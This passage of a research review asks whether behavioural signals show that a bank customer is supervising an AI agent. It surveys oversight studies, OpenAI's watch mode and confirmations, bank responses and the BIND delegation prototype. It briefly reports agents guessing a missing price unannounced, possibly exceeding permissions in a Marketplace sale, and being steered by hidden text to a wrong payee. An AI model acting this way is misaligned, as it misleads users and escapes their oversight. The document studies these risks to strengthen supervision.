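| Self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Participants who fixed the defect differed most clearly from those who missed it in how long they took and how much of that time they spent not typing. Multiplying the averages gives rough estimates of 6.7 minutes not typing and 4.1 minutes typing for those who fixed it, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 minutes for those who missed it. Most of the extra time was spent not typing. Keystroke rate, deletions, cursor speed and cursor travel, which are close to what behavioural biometric systems measure, did not distinguish the two groups.

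Participants may have been reading or thinking during the still periods, but they were probably waiting during some of them. Someone who spots a defect may ask the agent to fix it and then wait for the new code. The measures cover whole tasks, so they don't separate the attention that led someone to find a defect from the work that followed.

The difference in time without typing has a Cohen's d of 1.29. Under the formula Condrey uses for keystroke timing, a detector relying on this measure alone would be wrong at least 26% of the time. If it was right 74% of the time for both groups, its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of just under 3, about the same as for the illustrative question about the payee's name. But every participant was sitting at the computer. A customer who has left the house doesn't type either, so a lack of typing suggests attention only if other evidence shows that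 the customer is at the computer.

Gaze was less useful than it appears in the table. The lower fixation rate for fixed defects comes from pooling all the participants, some of whom move their eyes more than others. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute when they succeeded than when they failed, the reverse of the pooled result. After adjustment for time on the task and other factors, the relationship between fixation rate and success was too uncertain to rely on. The watch's heart and breathing measures did not reliably differ between fixed and missed defects, and the heart signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

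Self-rated thoroughness was also more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing people. The same 16 participants rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

*Attune* (2026), a study of people monitoring robots, concluded that an operator's attention was not a stable personal trait and depended partly on how easily the person could understand the robot. One participant grew bored when a robot got stuck and re-engaged when it seemed to discover something. This is a reason to doubt personal attention profiles, which the results above might seem to favour. A profile made while an agent paid a familiar bill might fit the same customer badly when the agent did something unexpected. Labelling the training data would also be hard, because several participants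 could not tell whether they remembered why they had looked somewhere or were making up a reason afterwards.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Supervising a browser agent is closer to the bill-paying case. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

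The participants supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it or skip the rest if they disagreed, and letting it play counted as approval. A participant who approved every step after careful thought would have given no input, just like one who had stopped watching.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision reduced errors in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows improvement in only ten. Two tasks got worse, and in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. The largest gain was on the pre-ticked box, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided as supervisors. On a page that made optional registration look compulsory, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so chance could easily explain a drop of that size.

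Some of the gain may also come from the agent. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask its user about the other five. Those five are a better test of the supervisor. With supervision, avoidance rates for them ranged from 25% to 82%, and four of the five rates were higher than those of people working alone.

Participants could get better outcomes without understanding the page better. They often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a manipulation they had not identified. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered no 66% of the time as supervisors and 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions,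 often missing some of the actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

This evidence of narrower attention and a heavier workload comes from questionnaires and interviews, not from eye tracking. Eye tracking might have made these supervisors look attentive, because they were watching what the agent was doing, but the manipulation was sometimes elsewhere on the page.

### Busy supervisors and still ones

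When an agent has prepared a payment, a customer who scrolls up and down, opens and closes the payment details, and taps "approve" gives a behavioural system plenty to score. A customer who instead holds a paper bill next to the screen and compares the account numbers for thirty seconds before tapping gives the system almost nothing to score, but is more likely to notice a wrong digit.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested whether activity reveals attention when it is read together with the task. They gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time and occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion to test their attention. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (rank correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation is built into the test, because a student who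 accepts every suggestion must also accept every wrong one.

The time students took before responding is a more independent clue, but it correlated only weakly with failure (−0.26). Students who ran their code more often tended to accept more wrong suggestions, even though frequent runs look diligent. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted code quickly and then ran it to see whether it worked. They conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement.

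Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading sensitive files, without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who were not. All these figures are self-reported.

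Although 83% of the developers in that survey said agents reduced their workload, 63% also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that approvals given out of habit or fatigue could mislead systems that learn from past approvals which permissions to grant. A bank that relaxed its checks because a customer always approved promptly might be trusting someone who does not read the requests.

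### Control before and after the agent acts

Much supervision happens when the agent is not running. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, or agreed a detailed plan with it before it wrote any code.

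A bank customer could do the same by setting a spending limit or a list of permitted payees. Those settings might stop a diverted payment more reliably than a bored person watching the screen. But the customer might have chosen them weeks earlier, so there would be no behaviour to score when the money moved. It may be better to score the customer's behaviour while the limit is being set, which could show who set it.

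Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, and they took shortcuts. They often assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read. The shortcuts are riskier for payments, because a developer can often undo a code change more easily than a customer can recover money.

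In a survey by Wu and colleagues about a year later, 57% of respondents said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed, which seems to contradict the finding that developers rarely watch agents. The developers interviewed in the earlier study gave their agents small, quick tasks, which may have made watching unnecessary, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the study was done. "Watching" in the survey could also mean anything from reading every step to glancing occasionally.

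Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a browser agent. Eight similarly wanted to do something else while the agent ran and come back later. Those who returned had trouble working out what had happened. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

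The researchers then designed a display that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. In a test with 12 new participants, 77.1% of judgements were correct with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. When participants mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A row of green ticks may have reassured them, because the display showed a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met.

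This experiment also casts doubt on time as a general sign of good supervision. With the old display, participants took an average of 271 seconds when they caught an error and 252 when they missed one. With the new display, the averages were 230 and 234 seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, successful participants took nearly twice as long as unsuccessful ones. A soft limit of five minutes may have hidden a larger difference in this experiment, but the results suggest that a bank could not apply a time threshold from one task to another.

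### Prompting a supervisor to look again

These weaknesses matter less if the system uses behaviour only to decide when to prompt the supervisor. A mistaken prompt delays the customer by a few seconds, whereas a mistaken refusal stops the payment. The system can also combine several signals with what it knows about the task. A tap half a second after the payment details appear would be normal for the usual electricity bill but worth querying for a new payee. *Looks Fine to Me* recommends studying signals in this way, with models fitted to each person and tied to particular events, but it did not test any prompt.

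The strongest test of the idea is a military simulation reported in *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026). In it, 25 military students supervised drones protecting a convoy while an eye tracker followed their gaze. If a student missed a critical change for three seconds, such as the loss of a drone, the system displayed a message, a colour change or a flashing box. Students performed significantly better with this system, and 88% did not notice the cues.

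The comparison condition had no such cues, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit would have remained if everyone had seen the same alerts regardless of gaze. Longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas went with worse performance, so a system that rewarded looking without regard to context would have favoured the students who performed worse. Jei and colleagues' system instead checked whether a student had looked at a particular event. That requires software that can recognise the event, and a bank can more easily detect that a payee is new than that the payee is wrong.

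Work on prompts that adapt to the supervisor is at an earlier stage. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes a system trained on simulated gaze to choose what to highlight, and reports only preliminary qualitative findings.

A prompt's effect may also be brief. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task immediately followed a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the drop is suggestive at best. If the drop is real, the effect of a warning at the start of the bill-paying errand could have worn off by the time the agent was ready to pay.

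What people are prompted to check may matter as much as when they are prompted. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of the rise. The share of cases in which participants made additional checks barely changed, from about 92% to 91%, but the share with checks aimed at a specific risk rose from 50% to 63%. A prompt such as "This account number differs from last month's" might therefore help a customer more than "Please review this payment", though none of these experiments compared the two.

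## Reports from banks, websites and agent products

OpenAI has released an agent that stops when its user seems to have stopped watching. Its newer agents mostly keep working after the user leaves, and come back for approval. Banks often cannot tell whether a customer is directing an agent. Most published statistics on agent traffic come from companies that sell tools for detecting it.

### Watch mode

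The feature, called watch mode, came with Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes it as a safeguard for websites where a mistake could do more harm than usual, such as email. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused. The user then saw a notice with a request to monitor the site and could either keep the task paused or watch it.

Watch mode only loosely checks that someone is present. It does not compare the user's behaviour with a profile, so a flatmate at the keyboard satisfies it as well as the customer does. OpenAI wanted users to supervise the agent attentively, but a customer may be moving the mouse while talking on the phone. Depending on how OpenAI measured inactivity, the agent could also have paused when a careful supervisor was sitting still.

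By July 2025, watch mode also covered banking sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that once ChatGPT agent was logged in to an email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task, and the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI had also trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, which it did in 89% of tests. Watch mode was therefore a backup for transfers the agent failed to refuse. OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode as it improved other safeguards and learned from real use.

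In June 2026, the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, still had a version of the feature. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says the agent will pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to ensure that the user is watching.

### Agents that keep working after the user leaves

By September 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent and was directing users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. The withdrawal notice in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* appears above older text that still lists watch mode, so readers can easily mistake watch mode for a current feature.

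ChatGPT Work uses a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described it as handling only public websites. By late November, OpenAI had extended it to sites that require a login and told users that a task could continue after they closed their computer or turned off their phone. The browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but OpenAI no longer lists the user's absence as a reason to pause. Some form of watch mode may remain on particular sites, but users can't watch the browser on a device that is turned off.

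The new design also gives a bank less behaviour to score. Customers type their username and password into a secure form in ChatGPT, which passes them to the remote browser, so the bank may receive the right password without the customer's typing rhythm. The login persists for later tasks until it expires, so paying next month's electricity bill might involve no typing by the customer.

OpenAI and Meta have released personal agents that work in the background. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes its agents, called dots, as "always-on agents" that take on continuing responsibilities. Users set rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Meta's agent, Muse, can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta requires separate approval for each purchase,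 even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment card.

These safeguards concern authorisation. Neither product is likely to apply watch mode as a general rule, because stopping whenever the user looked away would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work unattended. It is unclear whether either company requires users to be present while the agent is on banking sites.

### Asking before acting

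OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before any action that would affect the outside world, a safeguard separate from watch mode. Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI had tested Operator on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

To test this, OpenAI used 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and measured how often the agent asked when it should have. The average was 92%. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a version of Operator built on a newer model, o3, and said that it had asked before every financial transaction in the test. The figures published that July were slightly different:

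| Published | Agent | Asked when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, GPT-4o version | 92% |
| May 2025 | Operator, o3 version | 94% |
| July 2025 | Operator, GPT-4o version | 90.8% |
| July 2025 | Operator, o3 version | 92.1% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% |

OpenAI had probably changed the test or its scoring by July, since both versions of Operator scored lower than before. It considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. The agent again asked before every financial transaction. (OpenAI's January document also contains a figure of 94%, but that is how often Operator refused prohibited tasks such as banking transactions.)

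None of these rates shows whether the user read the request. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the rate at which the agent asked, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people supervising a coding agent fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. If Operator's users caught mistakes at that rate, confirmations would stop

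0.92 × 0.39 ≈ 0.36,

or about 36% of them. The true share could be much higher, because a wrong pair of shoes is easier to spot than a bug. A wrong account number may be closer to the bug. OpenAI found that Operator often misread long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, when it copied them from the screen. Showing a misread account number to the customer helps only if the customer checks the digits.

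A user's silence can also have opposite effects under different safeguards. In watch mode, the agent stops if the user is unresponsive. But *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, records that ChatGPT agent could in some cases continue if the user did not reply to its request for feedback.

The cloud browser's confirmation requests appear in the ChatGPT conversation, so the customer's reply, like the original instruction, goes to OpenAI, not the bank.

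### What banks do with behavioural scores

Banks mostly use behavioural biometrics in the background to look for fraud. They combine the match score with other evidence, such as the device, the payee and the size of the payment, so a poor match is seldom decisive on its own.

The other evidence matters even more when an agent is acting. Hinton (2026), in *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*, asked Kevin Gosschalk, chief executive of the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs, what would reveal that a purchase by Muse used a stolen card. "At the agent level, often nothing," Gosschalk replied. He said the signs would be in the account's history, mismatched payment details and the pace of transactions.

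Vendors are now adding agent detection. In November 2026 Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, announced tools for spotting agents "at the front door". Feedzai's *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026) promises banks a single view of trust across cybersecurity, identity and fraud. The announcement shows what Feedzai thinks banks will buy, but not whether the tools work.

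Banks seldom publish the error rates of their behavioural systems. They have a reason for secrecy, since details of a threshold could help an attacker. The public usually hears instead how much fraud a system has prevented, and that number says little about accuracy. As an illustration, suppose two banks each handle a million sessions, of which 100 are fraudulent:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
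| Frauds stopped | 80 | 80 |
| Genuine sessions interrupted | 500 | 20,000 |
| False rejection rate | 0.05% | 2% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 14% | 0.4% |

Both banks can announce the same success, but Bank B interrupts 40 times as many genuine customers. The total of stopped payments also rises when criminals try more often, even if the system has not improved, and a few large payments can make up most of its value. Another check would have caught some of the stopped payments anyway. Others may have been genuine payments that the customer gave up on or made some other way.

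### Agents in American bank accounts

In October 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents were operating inside customers' accounts at large American banks. The story came from an Axios article, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), which relied mainly on unnamed people familiar with the banks. It names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but gives no figures for accounts, sessions or losses.

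Most of the agents that Mills calls "unauthorized" had the customer's permission and password. The bank had not agreed to their use, because most banks require customers to log in themselves. An agent could therefore be unauthorised under the bank's terms even if its user had authorised everything it did.

In a smaller and more worrying group of cases, some banks had tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. But Mills's sources also said that many banks could not generally tell whether a user was directing an agent, so actions that looked independent may have been ones the customer asked for. One executive described struggling to tell one agent from another, and an agent with the customer's permission from one that had broken in.

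A day later, Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that some agents were attempting to make transactions. This goes slightly further than Mills, who had described unwanted transactions as something bank executives feared, especially where a customer had given an agent the power to buy things or move money. The Tom's Hardware article credits Axios, so it does not independently confirm the Axios report.

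Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That statement is consistent with the rest of the report if "rogue" excludes agents that customers let in. Mills's sources said the bank had nevertheless begun blocking outside agents, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

Most banks were allowing agents read-only access or moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps. This would let an agent check whether the electricity bill had been paid but not pay it. The bank would then have much less need to know whether the customer was watching, although the agent could still leak account information.

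### What the vendors count

Arkose Labs has published some of the most detailed figures on agents that log in and buy things, drawn from logins, registrations, checkouts and similar steps on its clients' sites between July and September 2026. In *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified disclosure of identity. By the end of September, 65.2% of Arkose's clients had seen agents at these steps.

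Agents were still rare, with about one session in 5,200 coming from an agent product that Arkose could name. At that rate, if a detector caught every agent and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 other sessions, about five in six of its flags would still be wrong. Out of 5.2 million sessions, it would correctly flag 1,000 and wrongly flag about 5,200. This problem would not show up in an experiment like *FP-Agent*, where agent sessions far outnumbered human ones.

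Arkose counts a disclosure as verified when it is signed under Web Bot Auth, a standard that lets a website check cryptographically which product sent a request. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent to sign at scale. Its successor can also sign, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains to website operators how to verify the signatures. A signature identifies the company that runs the agent but, as Gosschalk told Hinton, does not show who the user is or whether the user approved the action.

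Arkose Labs classed 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. The company says its agent-management product determines intent from behaviour, not from identity. It also uses behaviour to detect agents, including the timing of an AI model's reasoning. Both percentages rest on Arkose's own judgement, so the 77.4% is best read as the share of agent sessions that looked harmless to the company. An agent steered to the wrong payee by hidden text might also look harmless.

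The definitions also widen the gap between agents and bots. Arkose counts named products as agents and all other automation as bots, so a criminal's homemade agent counts as a bot. Gosschalk accepts that this explains "a meaningful part" of the difference. Arkose also has commercial interests here. It sells a product for telling good agents from bad ones, and its clients include Meta, whose Muse it describes as a good agent that does not disclose itself.

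Other vendors' figures differ from Arkose's because they measure different traffic. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports data from the security company HUMAN, in which Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of agent requests in October and Muse alone sent 59%. Product and search pages received 85% of the requests, whereas Arkose measures the later steps where people log in and pay. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports DataDome's finding that agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter. Over the same quarter, Arkose saw little growth in most agents, but Muse sessions rose more than 30-fold during September, the month Muse launched. All three companies sell protection against automated traffic, and none of these figures measures how many users were supervising their agents.

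### What field records leave out

A bank has to rely on its own alerts and its customers' complaints to work out which sessions came from agents, and both sources are incomplete. An experimenter already knows, having started those sessions.

An agent that passes for an ordinary browser is recorded as a person. Muse, for example, appears on networks as Chrome. If a detector misses such a session and nobody complains, the bank counts it as a correct decision. Some mistakes will go unreported, because a customer who does not notice a small overpayment will not complain. Arkose linked no Muse session to an attack, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Arkose would have detected one. Gosschalk argues that large-scale abuse would be noticed quickly, because Muse runs on a small set of recognisable browser configurations. Fraud with a single stolen card might take longer to notice.

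Customers who use agents with permission can also look like victims of account takeover, because the bank sees a login from an unfamiliar computer and typing and mouse movements that don't match the customer's. Instinct, a personal agent from a start-up of the same name, is an extreme case. It changes the apparent identity of its device as it moves between home and mobile networks, as attackers do. Arkose rated 96.8% of Instinct's sessions medium or high risk, compared with 24.9% for Muse, but linked none of Instinct's sessions to an attack. A bank that blocked every session rated medium or high risk would shut out nearly all of Instinct's users and might record each blocked payment as fraud prevented. A detector trained on those records would learn to treat delegation as fraud.

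A bank could settle some of these cases by asking customers. It could recruit volunteers to record when they use an agent and when they are watching it, then compare those records with its classifications. The bank would learn more about permission and presence than about attention, since people often don't realise they have stopped checking.

Even the customer may not know whether an agent had permission. In September 2026, Matt Robb posted screenshots of what happened when he used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. The agent negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already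 had.

Robb and Meta could at least go back to a record of the conversation. A bank sees the agent's clicks but not the instructions behind them. Hinton reports that Muse is due to get end-to-end encryption, which would hide the instructions from Meta too. Arkose argues in its report that an agent's behaviour would then be "the only evidence of intent", but the customer would presumably still have the conversation and could show it to the bank.

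## Prototypes and official rules for linking an agent's action to a person

A bank would have less need to see the customer's conversation with the agent if each payment came with evidence of who had delegated it. In August 2026, Benjamin and colleagues at Michigan State University published BIND, a prototype that could supply this evidence. It links an image of the user's face to one agent and one permitted task. EU payment rules already require a similar link between a customer's approval and a specific payee and amount. Both links record what the customer agreed to at one moment, but the agent may act much later.

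### How BIND ties a face to a task

BIND adapts fuzzy commitment, a cryptographic technique from 1999 that combines a secret with a biometric sample so that only a similar sample can recover the secret. In BIND, the secret is a code holding the agent's identity and its permissions for the task.

When the customer asks for the electricity bill to be paid, the agent works out which permissions it needs. Software encrypts these with the agent's identity, then adds redundancy to produce a code that can survive some errors. A camera takes a new picture of the customer, which a neural network and further processing turn into a string of bits as long as the code. The software combines the two strings by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The agent carries the result as its delegation token, along with the customer's encrypted user ID and a short hash for checking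 the recovered code.

To make the payment, the agent presents the token to an identity service that holds the customer's stored face profile. The service combines the profile with the token, again by exclusive-or. Bits that match between the profile and the new picture cancel out, and each bit that differs becomes an error in the code. Two pictures of one person never match exactly, so there are always some errors, but the service can correct them if there are few enough. It then checks the hash, logs the user and passes the encrypted permissions to a second service, which decrypts them and gives the agent its credentials.

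In a toy version, the permission is a single bit, 1, and the redundancy consists of repeating it five times:

| Step | Customer delegates | Flatmate delegates in the customer's name |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the task | 11111 | 11111 |
| New face sample | 10110 | 01011 |
| Delegation token | 01001 | 10100 |
| Customer's stored profile | 10010 | 10010 |
| Token combined with profile | 11011 | 00110 |
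| Majority vote | 1 (correct) | 0 (wrong) |

The customer's sample differs from the profile in one of five bits, so the majority vote still gives the right value. The flatmate's sample differs in three, so the vote gives the wrong value. In the real system, the hash would then fail to match and the agent would get no credentials.

BIND's real code is much longer. It turns 1,024 bits into 3,072 and can correct errors in about 14% of them. In the best test, on a set of frontal face photographs, the system recovered the code for 96% of genuine pairs and for no pairs of different people. At that rate, about one in 25 genuine delegations would fail and need another picture.

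The absence of false matches does not show that the system meets NIST's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The published percentages for that dataset move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 genuine and 500 impostor pairs. Zero false matches in 500 independent comparisons is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, or 60 times the ceiling. The 96% result was also the best of several face models and settings. The same model and settings gave 93% on a second dataset, with 0.12% false matches, and 89% on a third, with none. When the code held 4,096 bits, which would leave room for more detailed permissions, the model recovered it for only 76% to 85% of genuine pairs.

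Benjamin and colleagues call the delegation "non-repudiable", meaning that the customer could not later deny having made it, but they have not yet shown this. In their design, the identity service keeps the face profile unencrypted, although they say other techniques could protect it. They leave a rigorous security analysis to future work.

### What the token does not cover

The identity service compares the token with a stored profile, so the customer doesn't need to do anything when the agent acts. BIND is therefore evidence of identity at the moment of delegation, and of authorisation if the customer understood the permissions. It provides no evidence that the customer was present or attentive afterwards. Benjamin and colleagues describe it as proof of "human control and delegation of authority", but it supports the claim of delegation much better than the claim of control.

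Even the delegation depends on what the customer saw when approving it. The agent drafts its own permissions, so if hidden text has already misled it, the customer may use their face to approve permissions that name the wrong payee. To catch this, the customer would need to read the permissions on a trusted device that the agent does not control.

Narrow permissions would help more than a better camera. A token that allowed one payment of up to €90 to one electricity company before Friday would leave a hijacked agent little room to do harm. BIND can include time limits in the permissions. If the agent passes part of a task to another agent, the second agent must get its own token from the customer. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this is inefficient and suggest requiring it only for critical tasks.

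Circumstances can also change after the customer delegates. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message that is waiting to be sent when its recipient's contact details change or the user withdraws approval. A token that was valid when the customer made it would not reveal either change, so the service that issues the credentials would have to check again just before the agent acts.

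### Typing or touch in place of the face

Benjamin and colleagues tested BIND only on faces. The code can correct only about 14% of the bits, and even faces need help to stay within that limit. Typing and touch vary more from one sample to the next, but that does not by itself rule out typing.

BIND starts from the cosine similarity of two samples, ψ, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. After conversion to bits, the share that differ is approximately

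arccos(ψ) / π.

For a similarity of 0.3, that is 40%, far too many to correct. BIND therefore adds the same random numbers, scaled by a factor λ, to the new sample and the stored profile before converting them. This raises their similarity to

(ψ + λ²) / (1 + λ²).

With λ at 2.5, a similarity of 0.3 becomes 0.90, and only about 14% of the bits differ. A designer could choose a larger λ for typing so that more of the customer's own samples fit.

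But the added numbers also make strangers look more alike. If a flatmate's typing is closer to the profile than the customer's typing is today, any λ that accepts the customer will generally accept the flatmate too. A typing version of BIND would therefore have the error rates of whatever typing system it used. With the password systems that Parkinson and colleagues tested, limited to 0.1% false acceptances, only one to six in 100 genuine delegations would succeed.

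A long press on an approval button is more promising, since Ling and colleagues' touch system made few errors, perhaps because it partly recognises the shape of the finger.

Typing may have one advantage over a face, because the sample could contain part of the instruction. For example, the software could use the customer's typing of the payee's name as the biometric sample, which would tie the gesture more closely to the payment than a glance at a camera does. But the name would be short and would change from payee to payee, which makes the typist harder to recognise, and the customer might copy whatever name the agent displayed.

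### Standards for identifying agents

BIND would build on existing identity standards, which have no agreed way to link a person to an agent's later actions. OAuth, the most widely used, lets a person give an application a token for limited access to an account. *AI Identity*, a survey of these standards from April 2026, judges that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a chain in which one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third. Two newer standards, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, leave much of the identity problem to other systems. The survey found no standard that covers an agent from its first registration to accountability for what it does.

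Practice is further behind. According to figures the survey cites, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, no one can tell from a log entry which of them made a payment, let alone which employee asked for it.

Even a unique credential does not show how the software will behave. Existing technology can verify which running copy of a program is making a request, but the same copy can behave differently after reading a malicious web page. Zhou and Zhang distinguish two kinds of permission that would help. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant. "Pay my household bills this month" is a grant, and "Pay €84.20 to this account" is an approval. A behavioural match could accompany either,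 but a match made with the grant would be weeks old by the end of the month.

### Asking at each important action, or scoring throughout

A bank could ask the customer to approve every important action, or it could score the customer's behaviour throughout and interrupt only when the score falls. Approval has the advantage of applying to a specific action. It also needs no behavioural profile, so it can work for a customer who dictates or whose typing has changed after an injury. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that biometric checks should link deliberate approval to particular actions as well as establish that a person is there.

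One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, SUDP, enforces that link. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a separate custodian holds the account credentials and carries out only that operation. If the agent changed the account number after the customer approved the payment, the custodian would refuse to make the payment. A behavioural score provides no such check, because the customer's typing rhythm does not depend on what the agent does next.

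Approval requests interrupt the customer. Suppose the agent takes 40 actions to pay the bill, and each approval takes the customer ten seconds. Approving all of them would take nearly seven minutes, longer than the four-minute errand. Approving only the payment would take ten seconds but leave 39 actions unexamined, perhaps including one that changed the saved payee. *AI Identity* concludes that a standard method of sending approval requests to a person's phone cannot keep up with autonomous agents. This is a serious problem for a company whose agents act thousands of times a day, but a much smaller one for a household that pays six bills a month.

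Frequent requests also weaken approvals. NIST prefers sessions to constant demands for credentials because people look for ways round the demands, such as letting software remember a PIN. It then becomes unclear how recently the person authenticated. NIST also lists "authentication fatigue" as a threat, in which an attacker sends repeated requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. Even without an attacker, people may get into the habit of approving requests unread. If an agent is right 199 times out of 200, its customer rarely loses anything by doing this, and so has little reason to start reading before the wrong request arrives.

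An approval also does not extend to related actions. According to Zhou and Zhang, permission to read a document does not include permission to send it elsewhere. Similarly, a customer who approves the electricity payment has not agreed to let the agent pass a bank statement to another service. If the bank never asks about reading statements, the customer will have no chance to object.

Continuous scoring is meant to cover those gaps without interrupting anyone. It could detect that a flatmate had taken over the laptop between two approvals. This is an advantage when the customer and the agent take turns working on the same page. But in the bill-paying case, the customer gives the bank no input to score between approvals. When there is input, false rejections can still interrupt the customer.

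For a payment, an approval tied to the payee and amount is much better evidence than a running score. The bank could still use the score to decide when to ask for more evidence, such as a PIN if the approving press does not resemble the customer's. A spending limit would be a more reliable safeguard between approvals than either the approval or the score.

### What the rules require of banks

NIST's *Change Log* lists guidance on session monitoring, NIST's name for continuous authentication, as an addition to its revised identity guidelines. The revision replaced the previous version on 1 August 2025. Monitoring is optional, but an organisation that follows the guidelines and chooses to monitor must include it in a privacy risk assessment. The guidelines are written for US government services, so they are voluntary for private banks.

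NIST requires periodic reauthentication to confirm that the user has not walked away without logging out. Delegation undermines the reason for this rule, because a customer who delegates a payment may walk away on purpose. If a bank enforced the rule, the customer would have to come back at intervals. Each check would show who was there, but not whether they had looked at the agent's work.

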